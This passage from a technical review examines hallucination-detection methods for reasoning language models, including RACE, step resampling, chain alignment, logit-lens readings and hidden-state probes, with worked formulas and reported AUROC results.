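All four have a weight of 1, but they don't have equal influence. The contradiction score and the entity share can't exceed 1, whereas $S_{AA}$ reaches 1.61 when all five sampled answers differ.

### The theory behind the sum

Wang, Su and colleagues motivate the sum with an identity from information theory. For a given question, the joint uncertainty about the reasoning and the answer is

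$$H(R, A) = H(R) + H(A) - I(R, A)$$

The mutual information $I(R, A)$ measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. The researchers pair $S_{CC}$ with $H(R)$, $S_{AA}$ with $H(A)$, and $S_{CA}$ with $-I(R, A)$.

The pairing of $S_{CA}$ with $-I(R, A)$ is a mistake. $S_{CA}$ estimates how much uncertainty about the answer remains once the reasoning is known, which is $H(A \mid R)$. By definition,

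$$-I(R, A) = H(A \mid R) - H(A)$$

so $S_{CA}$ lacks the term $-H(A)$. Substituting the definition into the identity cancels $H(A)$ and leaves $H(R) + H(A \mid R)$. RACE's sum corresponds to $H(R) + H(A) + H(A \mid R)$, which counts $H(A)$ once too often. If $H(R)$ is 1.2, $H(A)$ is 0.9 and $H(A \mid R)$ is 0.1, the joint entropy is 1.3, but the quantity that RACE's sum corresponds to is 2.2.

Other parts of the score are also loosely connected to the identity, which was used to choose what to include but doesn't imply the score itself. $S_{CC}$ is an average probability of contradiction, not an entropy, and the entity share has no counterpart in the identity. $S_{CA}$ uses one chain to predict answers that came from other chains. Even a perfect estimate of the joint entropy would be an odd measure of error, since the entropy rises when a model has several correct routes to the same answer.

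Removing $S_{AA}$ from the sum lowered the AUROC on HotpotQA by 0.2 to 2.2 points for all five models in this test, so the surplus term does help. But when the researchers tuned the weights on the first 20 percent of a dataset, $S_{AA}$ received only 3 to 13 percent of the total weight in four trials. The plain sum may therefore count answer uncertainty too heavily, though the wider range of $S_{AA}$ could also explain its low weight. Tuning raised the AUROC on the remaining 80 percent by 0.4 to 4.5 points.

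### RACE's own results

On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Wang, Su and colleagues report these scores:

| Method | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction score only | Raw chains | 61.22 |
| SINdex | Answers | 74.50 |
| Average embedding similarity | Answers | 74.66 |
| Contradiction score only | Shortened chains | 74.98 |
| All four parts | Answers and raw chains | 75.48 |
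| All four parts (RACE) | Answers and shortened chains | 77.62 |

Computing the contradiction score from shortened chains instead of raw ones adds almost 14 points. Shortened chains alone do about as well as answers alone, and using both adds three points, which suggests that the two help detect partly different errors. The contradiction score is the most useful part of RACE. Removing it lowered performance on HotpotQA by 2.0 to 3.3 points, more than removing any other part did with any of the five models. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the contradiction score alone did as well as the full sum. The entity share alone was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 51 to 57.

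The full comparison covers seven reasoning models on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. RACE beat the best answer-level baseline in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, typically by about three points. This is a demanding standard because the best baseline varies from one combination to the next. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 80.33 and RACE 77.40.

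The comparison is also uneven because RACE uses an extra 8-billion-parameter model that the baselines lack. In one experiment, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model, without asking it to reason, and RACE treated the whole response as both reasoning and answer. RACE and the other sampling methods therefore had exactly the same text. RACE still beat the best baseline by about one point on three datasets and lost by 0.7 points on SQuAD. When the prompt asked the same model to think step by step, RACE led by 1.6 to 2.7 points on all four datasets. Some of RACE's advantage therefore probably comes from the extra model rather than from comparing the reasoning.

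RACE adds little time to sampling. In the timing test on 100 questions, shortening the chains took 2.10 seconds and scoring took 0.82 seconds. The total time was 49.4 percent longer than generating a single answer. The researchers report an increase of 40.7 percent for SINdex, although their figures in seconds give 40.1 percent. Comparing raw chains took longer than running all of RACE, with an increase of 54.3 percent, because the NLI model had much more text to process.

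### A re-run with mixed results

Zhang and colleagues used RACE as a baseline for their own detector. They ran the official code without changes, including its extractor, on six sampled chains per question. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on TriviaQA, they got an AUROC of 49.94, which is chance level, while Wang, Su and colleagues had reported 81.81.

A fault in RACE is unlikely to be the cause, because most other methods failed on the same model and dataset. The answer-level sampling methods scored at chance, and so did an ordinary probe trained on labelled hidden states (48.83). The labels weren't just noise, since TSV, a different detector trained with labels, reached 85.73. The two papers' set-ups differ in the same ways that made their answer-level scores hard to compare, and neither paper isolates the cause.

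The rest of the re-run is more informative. This table compares RACE with the best of the three answer-level sampling methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, which are semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and word overlap:

| Model and dataset | Best answer-level method (AUROC) | RACE (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 65.60 | 67.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 62.03 | 86.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 72.51 | 72.55 |
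| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 56.13 | 63.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 58.64 | 62.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 50.33 | 49.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 61.98 | 68.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 59.15 | 53.55 |

RACE is ahead in six of the eight rows, but its lead ranges from nothing to 25 points. The test portions of TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MATH-500 have only about 200 and 125 questions, so gaps of a few points there could be chance. The re-run omits SINdex and average embedding similarity, the strongest answer-level methods in the original paper, so RACE may look better than it would against them. The extractor also learned only from factual questions, so maths problems may fall outside the conditions RACE was built for.

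### Resampling from a single step

RACE compares a step with chains sampled independently from the first word, and some of those chains may never reach the point that the step is about. Resampling from the middle of a chain avoids this problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* to test whether the confidence that models express matches their actual confidence, which required a confidence value for each step.

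To score a step $s_i$, they give the model the question and all the steps before $s_i$, and have it continue from there ten times, for up to 200 tokens each. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then answers yes or no to whether $s_i$ is consistent with each continuation. The step's confidence is the share of yes answers:

$$C_S(s_i) = \frac{\text{number of continuations consistent with } s_i}{10}$$

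Suppose one step of a path in the bike-trip example puts the second stop 15 miles before the end, and the next step puts that stop at mile 45. If eight of the ten continuations are consistent with mile 45, that next step scores 0.8.

Chains from reasoning models can have hundreds of steps, so the researchers score at most 20 per chain, always including the first and last, and average the results. Even then, one chain can require 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens, about twice the limit they set for the chain itself. When they scored up to 100 steps per chain instead, averages over a whole dataset barely changed. A hallucination detector would need each chain's score to be stable, which is a stricter requirement.

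The average can also hide a low score on a crucial step. If 19 steps score 1.0 and one scores 0.2, the chain scores 0.96. Mistakes also carry over, because every continuation starts from the original text. Once a chain contains the claim that Robert Smith founded Smith & Nance, the continuations are likely to stay consistent with it, and later steps about Smith & Nance can score 1.0. Only steps at or near the original mistake are likely to seem unstable, whereas RACE's independent chains can contradict the false premise wherever it appears.

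Gani and colleagues didn't test the score as a hallucination detector, but their averages aren't encouraging. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 63 percent of the questions right on AIME, a maths competition, and 6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its average step confidence fell only from 0.73 to 0.65. For QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped from 87 to 11 percent and step confidence from 0.79 to 0.70. A model's steps can therefore stay fairly stable while nearly all of its answers are wrong. The two datasets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the score could still rank answers usefully within each one.

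The scores were also only weakly related to how confident the steps sounded. A second model rated how decisively each step was worded, and the rank correlation between that rating and step confidence was 0.16, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Resampling therefore provides information that a reader couldn't get from the tone of a single chain.

### Matching the steps of two chains

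*Adaptive Semantic Branching* (Kim and Lee, 2026) finds where two complete chains diverge, which neither RACE nor resampling shows. It matches their steps in order using dynamic time warping, which can handle one chain taking two steps to do what another does in one. The method comes from speech recognition in the 1970s, where it was used to match recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds.

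The method starts with a cost $c(i,j)$ for matching step $i$ of chain A with step $j$ of chain B, equal to one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. It then looks for the cheapest way through both chains from start to finish without ever going backwards. In the standard form, the lowest total cost of reaching the pair $(i,j)$ is

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

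Take two chains of three steps each, with these costs:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The route with the lowest total, 1.2, matches A1 with both B1 and B2, then A2 and A3 with B3. Each step of A gets the similarity $s_i$ of its best match on this route, which is 0.9 for A1, 0.7 for A2 and 0.4 for A3.

To find where the chains diverge, Kim and Lee try every possible split of A's $m$ steps and compare the average similarity before and after it:

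$$J = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)}\;\left(\bar s_{\text{before}} - \bar s_{\text{after}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of A's steps that come before the split, and the two terms in brackets are the averages.

The factor in front gives more weight to splits near the middle, so that one odd step at either end doesn't decide the result. In the example, a split after A1 scores 0.16 and a split after A2 scores 0.19, so the method places the divergence after A2.

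Kim and Lee use this point to generate new solutions. They sample seven chains for a problem and pick two that reached different answers. The model then receives the first chain up to the split, along with up to three steps from the other chain, and writes a new solution. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 competition maths problems, the seven original chains included a correct answer for 445 problems, and the new solutions raised this to 455. The new solutions required 576 extra generations, and Kim and Lee didn't compare them with 576 more ordinary samples, which might have found as many correct answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the split points are in the right places.

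One weakness of using this matching to detect hallucinations is that it builds each step's vector from the step's words and every string of four consecutive characters. "The second stop is at mile 45" and "The second stop is at mile 40" differ in one word and one such string, so their similarity is about 0.95, although only one of them can be true. Two steps that make the same point in different words can look unrelated. Matching in order is also a problem because two chains may work out the same facts in a different order. An NLI model could check the matched pairs for contradictions. Better vectors, possibly the hidden states of the model that wrote the steps, could make the matching depend less on wording.

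## Why written steps and hidden states are hard to compare

Written steps are hard to match with hidden states partly because even a short step has so many hidden states. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B, a small model common in this research, with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. Each token has one vector at each layer, so a 20-token step, about one ordinary sentence, has 20 × 28 × 3,584 numbers, or about two million.

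Hidden states add no outside information. The model computes them from the prompt and the text using its fixed weights, so anyone who has the prompt, text and weights can recompute them.

### Recomputing hidden states from the text

Every token in a written chain has its own hidden states, so the text and the hidden states are not two separate records of the model's reasoning. Each of these vectors depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that shows this dependence. When a user edits one vector, only vectors in higher layers at the same or later tokens can change.

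A researcher who kept only the text can therefore feed the prompt and the chain back into the model to recover the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences. The input must contain exactly the same tokens, including the markers around the prompt and the reasoning.

Encoding a step in isolation gives a different vector than encoding it in context. If the model receives only "That puts it at mile 45", nothing in the input shows that "it" is the second stop of the bike trip. Song and colleagues' formula turns each segment $u_i$ of the chain into one vector, $\text{Enc}(u_i)$, with the segment as the only input. This vector doesn't represent the model's state when it wrote the sentence, and it can't reflect a conflict with an earlier step.

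"Comparing text with hidden states" can therefore refer to three problems: choosing the tokens and layers that represent a step, finding the matching step in another path, and deciding whether a step's vector and an answer's vector are comparable in meaning. Song and colleagues call the third problem the "representational alignment barrier". They call the lack of comparable evidence in a single path the "signal scarcity barrier".

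### Choosing tokens and layers

Whether a probe works can depend on which tokens it uses. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose, using hidden states from partway through its chain of thought. Linear probes on a single token's vector scored near chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, did far better. Li, Yang and colleagues cite accuracies of 31.85 percent for the linear probes and 87.98 percent for the attention probes on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The layer also matters. The final answer was readable in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and in the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's.

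A vector can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" could be read from the vectors at both the Dallas token and the last token of the prompt. Replacing the state or country in the vector at the city's token could change the answer to the matching capital in 92 to 98 percent of cases, but the model didn't use the same information at the last token. A method that pools all of a step's tokens into one vector therefore mixes information the model uses with information it doesn't.

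### Finding the corresponding step in another path

Hidden states make it harder to match steps between paths, because each vector reflects everything that came before it. The same sentence can have different vectors in two paths. A gap between the vectors could therefore mean that the steps disagree or that the paths began differently.

Temporary answers might help match points in different reasoning paths. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded any confident answer that it later abandoned. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median overlap between two paths for the same problem was 0.71, measured as the number of temporary answers they shared divided by the number that appeared in either path.

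The same temporary answer also tended to occur at a similar point in different chains. The median standard deviation of its position was 0.005 of the chain's length. But this rose to only 0.011 when the researchers shuffled positions across problems, so position is weak evidence of which problem a chain belongs to. Many chains also had no temporary answers to match, only a final one.

### Why equal length doesn't make vectors comparable

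Once two steps are paired, the obvious way to compare their vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

All of a model's hidden states have the same number of dimensions, so the formula always returns a number. That number is meaningful only if a given direction represents the same thing in both vectors.

Suppose two encoders turn the answers to the bike-trip question into vectors of two numbers:

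| | "25 miles" | "40 miles" |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Encoder B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Encoder B's vectors are those of A after a quarter turn. Both encoders separate the two answers equally well, and turning B's vectors back recovers A's exactly. A probe with weights $w$ also works on B if its weights make the same turn $R$, because

$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top h$$

However, comparing across the encoders gives wrong results. "25 miles" from A and "25 miles" from B have a similarity of 0, while "40 miles" from A and "25 miles" from B have a similarity of 1. A detector that used A for answers and B for steps would score the wrong answer as a perfect match for the correct reasoning.

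A shared offset causes the opposite problem by making different vectors look similar. Adding (10, 10) to both of A's vectors gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose similarity is 0.995, although the difference between them hasn't changed. Subtracting the average vector removes an offset. Undoing an unknown rotation takes more work, such as fitting a map on pairs of vectors known to correspond.

Layers of one model are more closely related than two separate encoders, since each layer adds its output to the vector from the layer below. Even so, the direction associated with a word can change a lot between layers. Zahedi and colleagues compared two directions for each of 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The first is the direction the output matrix uses to score the word. The second is the direction at a given layer that, on average, raises the word's score most after the remaining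 layers have processed it. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

The token's position also matters. In prompts where the model names a country's capital, such as "Paris" for "France", pushing the last token's vector along the output direction for another capital, such as Tokyo, made that capital the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items from layer 7 onwards. Replacing the country at its own token required the other kind of direction, which at layer 20 produced the new country's capital for 73 percent of pairs, compared with 2 percent for the output direction. Comparing a vector from the middle of a step with one from the end of an answer can therefore be misleading, even when both come from the same model and layer.

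### Reading hidden states as words

The logit lens avoids comparing vectors by translating hidden states into words. A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The lens applies the same conversion to the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ from any layer $\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here norm is the model's own final rescaling, $W$ is the output matrix, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Because the directions that represent words change between layers, the lens can miss a word in early layers. The tuned lens, a variant, first applies a learned correction to each layer.

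*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that lens readings usually follow a prediction through the layers at one token, rather than an answer along the generated text. Li, Yang and colleagues took readings at the end of every written step to see whether the text kept pace with the model's internal prediction. They tested nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering maths, logic, planning and science, using greedy decoding and 60 to 300 questions from each benchmark.

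At each step $t$, they treated the model as committed to the correct answer if the lens gave that answer's token a probability $p_t$ above 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far ($c_t = 1$) or not ($c_t = 0$). Their main measure, Belief-CoT Agreement, is the share of the $T$ steps on which the two match:

$$\text{BCA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathbb{1}(p_t > 0.3) = c_t\big]$$

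Suppose the probabilities over five steps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the text first gives the answer in step 4. The lens and the text match in steps 1, 4 and 5, so the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6.

Agreement averaged 61.9 percent across all models and benchmarks and ranged from 4.4 to 91.6 percent. Low agreement didn't imply wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly answered 98.3 percent of the questions in ProsQA, a planning benchmark, but its agreement there was 32.9 percent. A detector that treated every such mismatch as a warning would flag many correct answers.

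### How far to trust the lens readings

Some checks on this study are reassuring. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 moved average agreement by less than 0.3 percentage points, and the tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 percent of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. Patchscopes, which decodes a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt, agreed with the logit lens on about 75 percent of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't.

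A missed commitment lowers the measured agreement if the text has already given the answer, but raises it if the text hasn't. Li, Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their agreement figures are lower bounds therefore doesn't follow.

Their best-known finding is that 58.0 percent of 168,302 mismatches were "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text written after the model had settled on its answer. The printed criterion requires a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, but not a high probability, so it also covers steps where the text has given the answer and the lens still doesn't show it. About 85 percent of the confabulated steps came from questions where the lens output had not settled on the answer two or more steps before the text gave it, which is hard to reconcile with long stretches of writing after an early decision. In a separate check on 1,704 of the confabulated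 steps, the average probability was 0.85, so the interpretation fits that subset.

The researchers also replaced the text of one such step with text from another question and left the rest of the chain unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. These steps seem to matter less, but the others didn't matter much either. PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark, was an exception, with a fall of 8.8 points.

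For hallucination detection, the biggest limitation is that the lens tested for the correct answer, not the one the model eventually gave. If a model reaches a wrong answer immediately and never writes the right one, the lens and the text are both negative at every step, so the measure records perfect agreement.

Scalena and colleagues avoided this by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. The sentence that produced the largest jump in confidence came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the chain for Gemma 4 26B, depending on the dataset, and 43 to 68 percent of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. These figures exclude questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where the answer might settle even sooner.

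They also altered a fifth of the numbers in chains that gpt-oss-20b had written for a maths competition. The answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs when they changed numbers after the jump, and in 61 percent when they changed numbers before it. The comparison is a little uneven because in the second case they also removed the later text, and that text might have corrected some of the errors.

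How far the text lags behind the hidden states seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a second model that used only the text to detect whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice much earlier than the text-only model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate. The difference between the two datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS.

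The hidden states of individual steps can still be useful. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) report that these states reflect whether intermediate steps are true, and they use a predictor trained on them to choose between possible reasoning paths. However, it is a mistake to assume that the text and the hidden states of the same step should always point to the same answer.

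### Reasoning can weaken the signals themselves

Welch and colleagues found that reasoning can make answer probabilities less useful for ranking answers. It can also weaken other detection signals. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with answers to three prompts that ask for intermediate steps. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct. To get direct answers from the DeepSeek model, they inserted an empty reasoning block.

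In a pilot test on MMLU, reasoning raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.62 to 77.36 percent and cut the entropy of its answer options by 87 percent. But the AUROC of the option probabilities fell from 71.78 to 64.23, so the remaining mistakes were harder to spot from those probabilities.

The main experiment used eight detectors, including perplexity, EigenScore, the model's stated certainty and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. Another version of SelfCheckGPT prompts a model to check the answer. Sharpness measures how concentrated the model's activations are across the input, and the hidden score and attention score come from LLM-Check, a method that analyses a single response. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA for the plain "step by step" prompt, with labels based on text matching:

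| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | DeepSeek 8B, direct | DeepSeek 8B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 75.56 | 69.86 | 54.17 | 51.42 |
| Sharpness | 75.30 | 69.53 | 54.12 | 51.25 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 82.21 | 77.87 | 71.32 | 54.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 77.20 | 69.32 | 73.45 | 62.55 |
| Stated certainty | 64.39 | 59.39 | not reported | not reported |
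| EigenScore | 70.39 | 67.62 | 57.16 | 52.57 |
| Hidden score | 59.43 | 57.24 | 53.57 | 53.62 |
| Attention score | 55.13 | 56.86 | 53.15 | 65.04 |

Most of the losses are between 2 and 11 points, but the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT lost 17 points on the DeepSeek model. Reasoning may correct the easy mistakes and leave the difficult ones, which would lower AUROC without weakening the signal for any given answer. That could explain part of the fall on MMLU. This explanation is less convincing on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose by only 2.2 points for Llama and 1.4 for DeepSeek.

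Across four datasets, Cheng and colleagues count 440 of 768 settings, or 57 percent, in which reasoning lowered the AUROC. But they published scores for stated certainty in only 54 of the 96 settings that tested it, so the share of reported comparisons is closer to 61 percent. Both figures are only moderately above the 50 percent expected if reasoning made no systematic difference. The effect also depends on how answers are labeled. When Cheng and colleagues judged answers by meaning instead of matching text, reasoning raised the AUROC of perplexity for the DeepSeek model on TriviaQA from 51.59 to 65.88.

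They conclude that detectors which compare several samples cope better with reasoning than those that use internal states or the model's own assessment. Their counts support this only in part. EigenScore fell in 48 of 96 settings, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT in 56 and its prompt version in 68, whereas the attention score, an internal measure from a single response, fell in only 41.

If reasoning hides some of the evidence, a detector could also read the hidden states from when the model answers the same question without reasoning. But reasoning often changes the answer, and then those hidden states correspond to a different claim from the one the detector has to judge.

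## Assigning hidden states to individual reasoning steps

To match a written step with hidden states, researchers have to decide where the step begins and ends, and how to turn its vectors into one. Both decisions affect which errors a detector can find, even in a single path.

### Where to cut the chain

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at line breaks. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of uncertainty during reasoning, splits finished maths solutions at blank lines. For training, it uses blocks of 50 tokens instead, because a model in training can format its text irregularly. Fixed blocks work on any text, but they can start or end in the middle of a calculation.

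*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step, but some steps in its printed examples contain several sentences. One includes both a claim and its retraction, so a single vector has to represent both. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) keeps a dataset's own step boundaries where they exist, and otherwise splits at line breaks and sentence ends.

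Explicit markers such as "Step 3:" are clearer, but only some chains contain them. Connectives such as "so" and "wait" often show where the reasoning changes direction, but they also occur inside ordinary sentences, and a model can change direction without one. In "The second stop is 15 miles before the end, so it's at mile 45", a cut at "so" separates the premise from the conclusion, whereas a cut at the full stop keeps them together.

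### Reading one vector from a step

The last token's vector can reflect the whole step, because the model computes it from all the tokens up to that point. But the last token is often a full stop, and its vector also helps predict the next sentence. Averaging over the step avoids relying on one token, but dilutes a local error. If "45" is the only wrong token out of twelve, its vector makes up a twelfth of the average. A compromise is to average the vectors in a short window just before the next step marker, but this can miss an error near the start of a long step.

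Lu and colleagues average over the whole step but give later tokens more weight. For a step with $L$ tokens and hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, they compute

$$\tilde z = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}\, h_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{j-1}{L-1}$$

and then rescale the result to length 1. The weighting is mild. In a 30-token step, the first token gets 1.9 percent of the weight and the last gets 5.3 percent, compared with 3.3 percent each in a plain average.

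They tested several ways of reading a step by training probes to tell hallucinated steps from correct ones in chains written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| What the probe receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the step's token probabilities, no hidden states | 74.68 |
| Average over all tokens so far | 82.27 |
| Vector of the step's least probable token | 83.69 |
| Vector of the step's last token | 85.54 |
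| Largest value in each dimension across the step | 86.23 |
| Average over the step, weighted towards improbable tokens | 86.62 |
| Average over the step, weighted towards later tokens | 87.83 |

Every way of reading the current step's hidden states did better than averaging over all tokens so far. The differences among the best few are small compared with the 1.6-point margin that Lu and colleagues report on their own result.

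Their argument for favouring later tokens is that each token's vector equals the previous one plus an increment. A plain average over 30 tokens then gives the first increment full weight and the last one a weight of 1/30. By this reasoning, the last token's vector should be the best choice, because it contains every increment in full. That vector scored 2.3 points lower than the weighted average, so the argument can't be the whole explanation.

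### Why averaging over the whole prefix hides new steps

A prefix is everything the model has written up to some point in the chain. If a detector averages the hidden states of all its tokens, the newest step $t$ contributes only

$$\frac{L_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i}$$

of the result, where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in step $i$. After 900 tokens, a new 30-token step makes up 30/930, or 3.2 percent. If all steps have the same length, the tenth contributes a tenth of the average and the hundredth only a hundredth. A false claim late in a long chain therefore barely moves the average, even if it changes every vector in its own step.

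The sum of the new step's vectors can still be recovered from two consecutive averages by multiplying each by its number of tokens and subtracting the earlier result from the later one. A probe that receives only the latest average can't do this, so averaging over just the new step is easier.

### Separating a bad step from a chain that has gone wrong

A reasoning step can be valid even if it builds on an earlier mistake. If a model wrongly puts the second stop of the bike trip at mile 40, subtracting 20 from 40 is a correct calculation based on a false premise. Lu and colleagues therefore give each step two scores. The step score $c_t^{\text{step}}$ estimates the probability that step $t$ introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix score $c_t^{\text{prefix}}$ estimates the probability that the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong. The prefix score can fall again if the model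 corrects itself.

Both scores come from small probes that receive the same weighted vector $z_t$, and the prefix probe also receives the step score:

$$c_t^{\text{prefix}} = g(z_t,\, c_t^{\text{step}})$$

The vector covers only the current step's tokens, but their hidden states depend on all the earlier text, so the probe can still detect an earlier mistake. The probe doesn't receive its own previous scores. Lu and colleagues describe the prefix score as a state that should usually change slowly, but nothing in the formula enforces this.

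The prefix probe learns from a label $A_t$ for every prefix, with a penalty that has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}(c_t^{\text{prefix}}, A_t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \max(0,\; c_t^{\text{step}} - c_t^{\text{prefix}})^2\,(c_t^{\text{step}})^2$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for giving a low probability to the true label. The weight $w_t$ is 1 except at the last step, which has a separate setting meant to make the final prediction count more. The second part applies when the step score is higher than the prefix score. If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.4, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 0.5² × 0.9², or about 0.20. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, it is only about 0.004, so low step scores have little effect.

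This second part never penalises a prefix score for staying too high. Lu and colleagues report that the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls slowly after a correction. They present this asymmetry as a property of hallucination, but their training penalty could be causing some of it.

In one of their examples, the model was asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identified Descartes, discussed his birthplace in a confused way, and finally gave the correct dates. The prefix score rose from 0.22 to 0.88 during the discussion of his birthplace. It was still 0.71 at the last step, although the chain had been labelled sound for eight steps. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would have flagged a correct answer.

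### How reliable the labels and results are

The questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset where each question needs several facts, and from a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Three models wrote about 8,200 usable chains with over 200,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first judged whether each final answer was correct, then labelled every step and prefix. Lu and colleagues discarded chains whose last prefix label didn't match that judgement. Experts then checked 5 percent of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96 percent of those labels.

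Telling the labelling model whether the answer was correct can spread errors in the reference answer to the step labels, because the model has to find a point where the reasoning failed whenever the answer is marked wrong. This seems to have happened in one of the printed examples, a puzzle about five golfers. The question is which golfer finished second-to-last, and one of the clues is "Mya finished second-to-last". The answering model chose Mya, which is correct for the puzzle as printed, but the reference answer was Dan. The answering model's reasoning was still badly confused. At one step it claimed that two compatible clues contradicted each other, and that step was labelled "correct". One example can't show how common such mistakes are.

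These are the AUROC values for the prefix average and for the method by Lu and colleagues:

| What the probe predicts, and its input | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels, prefix average | 82.27 | 80.95 | 90.38 |
| Step labels, weighted step vector | 87.83 | 86.70 | 93.27 |
| Prefix labels at all steps, prefix average | 86.71 | 86.72 | 87.28 |
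| Prefix labels at all steps, their method | 87.30 | 88.02 | 87.98 |
| Final answer, prefix average | 61.14 | 78.70 | 91.34 |
| Final answer, their method | 72.69 | 81.05 | 92.18 |

Averaging over the prefix lowers the probe's score by 3 to 6 points when the probe evaluates one step, but by only about 1 point when it evaluates the chain so far. For the final answer, the new method has a clear advantage only on Llama.

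Lu and colleagues also say that their method correctly identifies 78 percent of chains. This matches its accuracy on Llama, where 73 percent of the final answers were wrong, so labelling every chain a hallucination would be nearly as accurate. At a threshold of 0.5, the step probes found only about a third of the hallucinated steps in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with over 80 percent in the last third.

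### Looking for a jump between steps

Alvarez and Baheri try to find the first wrong step from how the hidden states move. They average the last layer's vectors within each step, which turns a chain into a sequence of points, and look for a sudden jump. Their system, GeoReason, has a teacher that uses correctness labels and a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's scores without the labels.

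The teacher first subtracts the average vector of the chain's correct steps and divides by their spread. It then reduces each vector to 16 numbers with contrastive principal component analysis, a method for finding directions in which one group of points stands out from another. With $\mu_0$ and $C_0$ as the mean and covariance of correct steps, and $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ as those of wrong steps (mainly the first wrong step in each chain), it computes

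$$M = (\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top + C_1 - \alpha C_0$$

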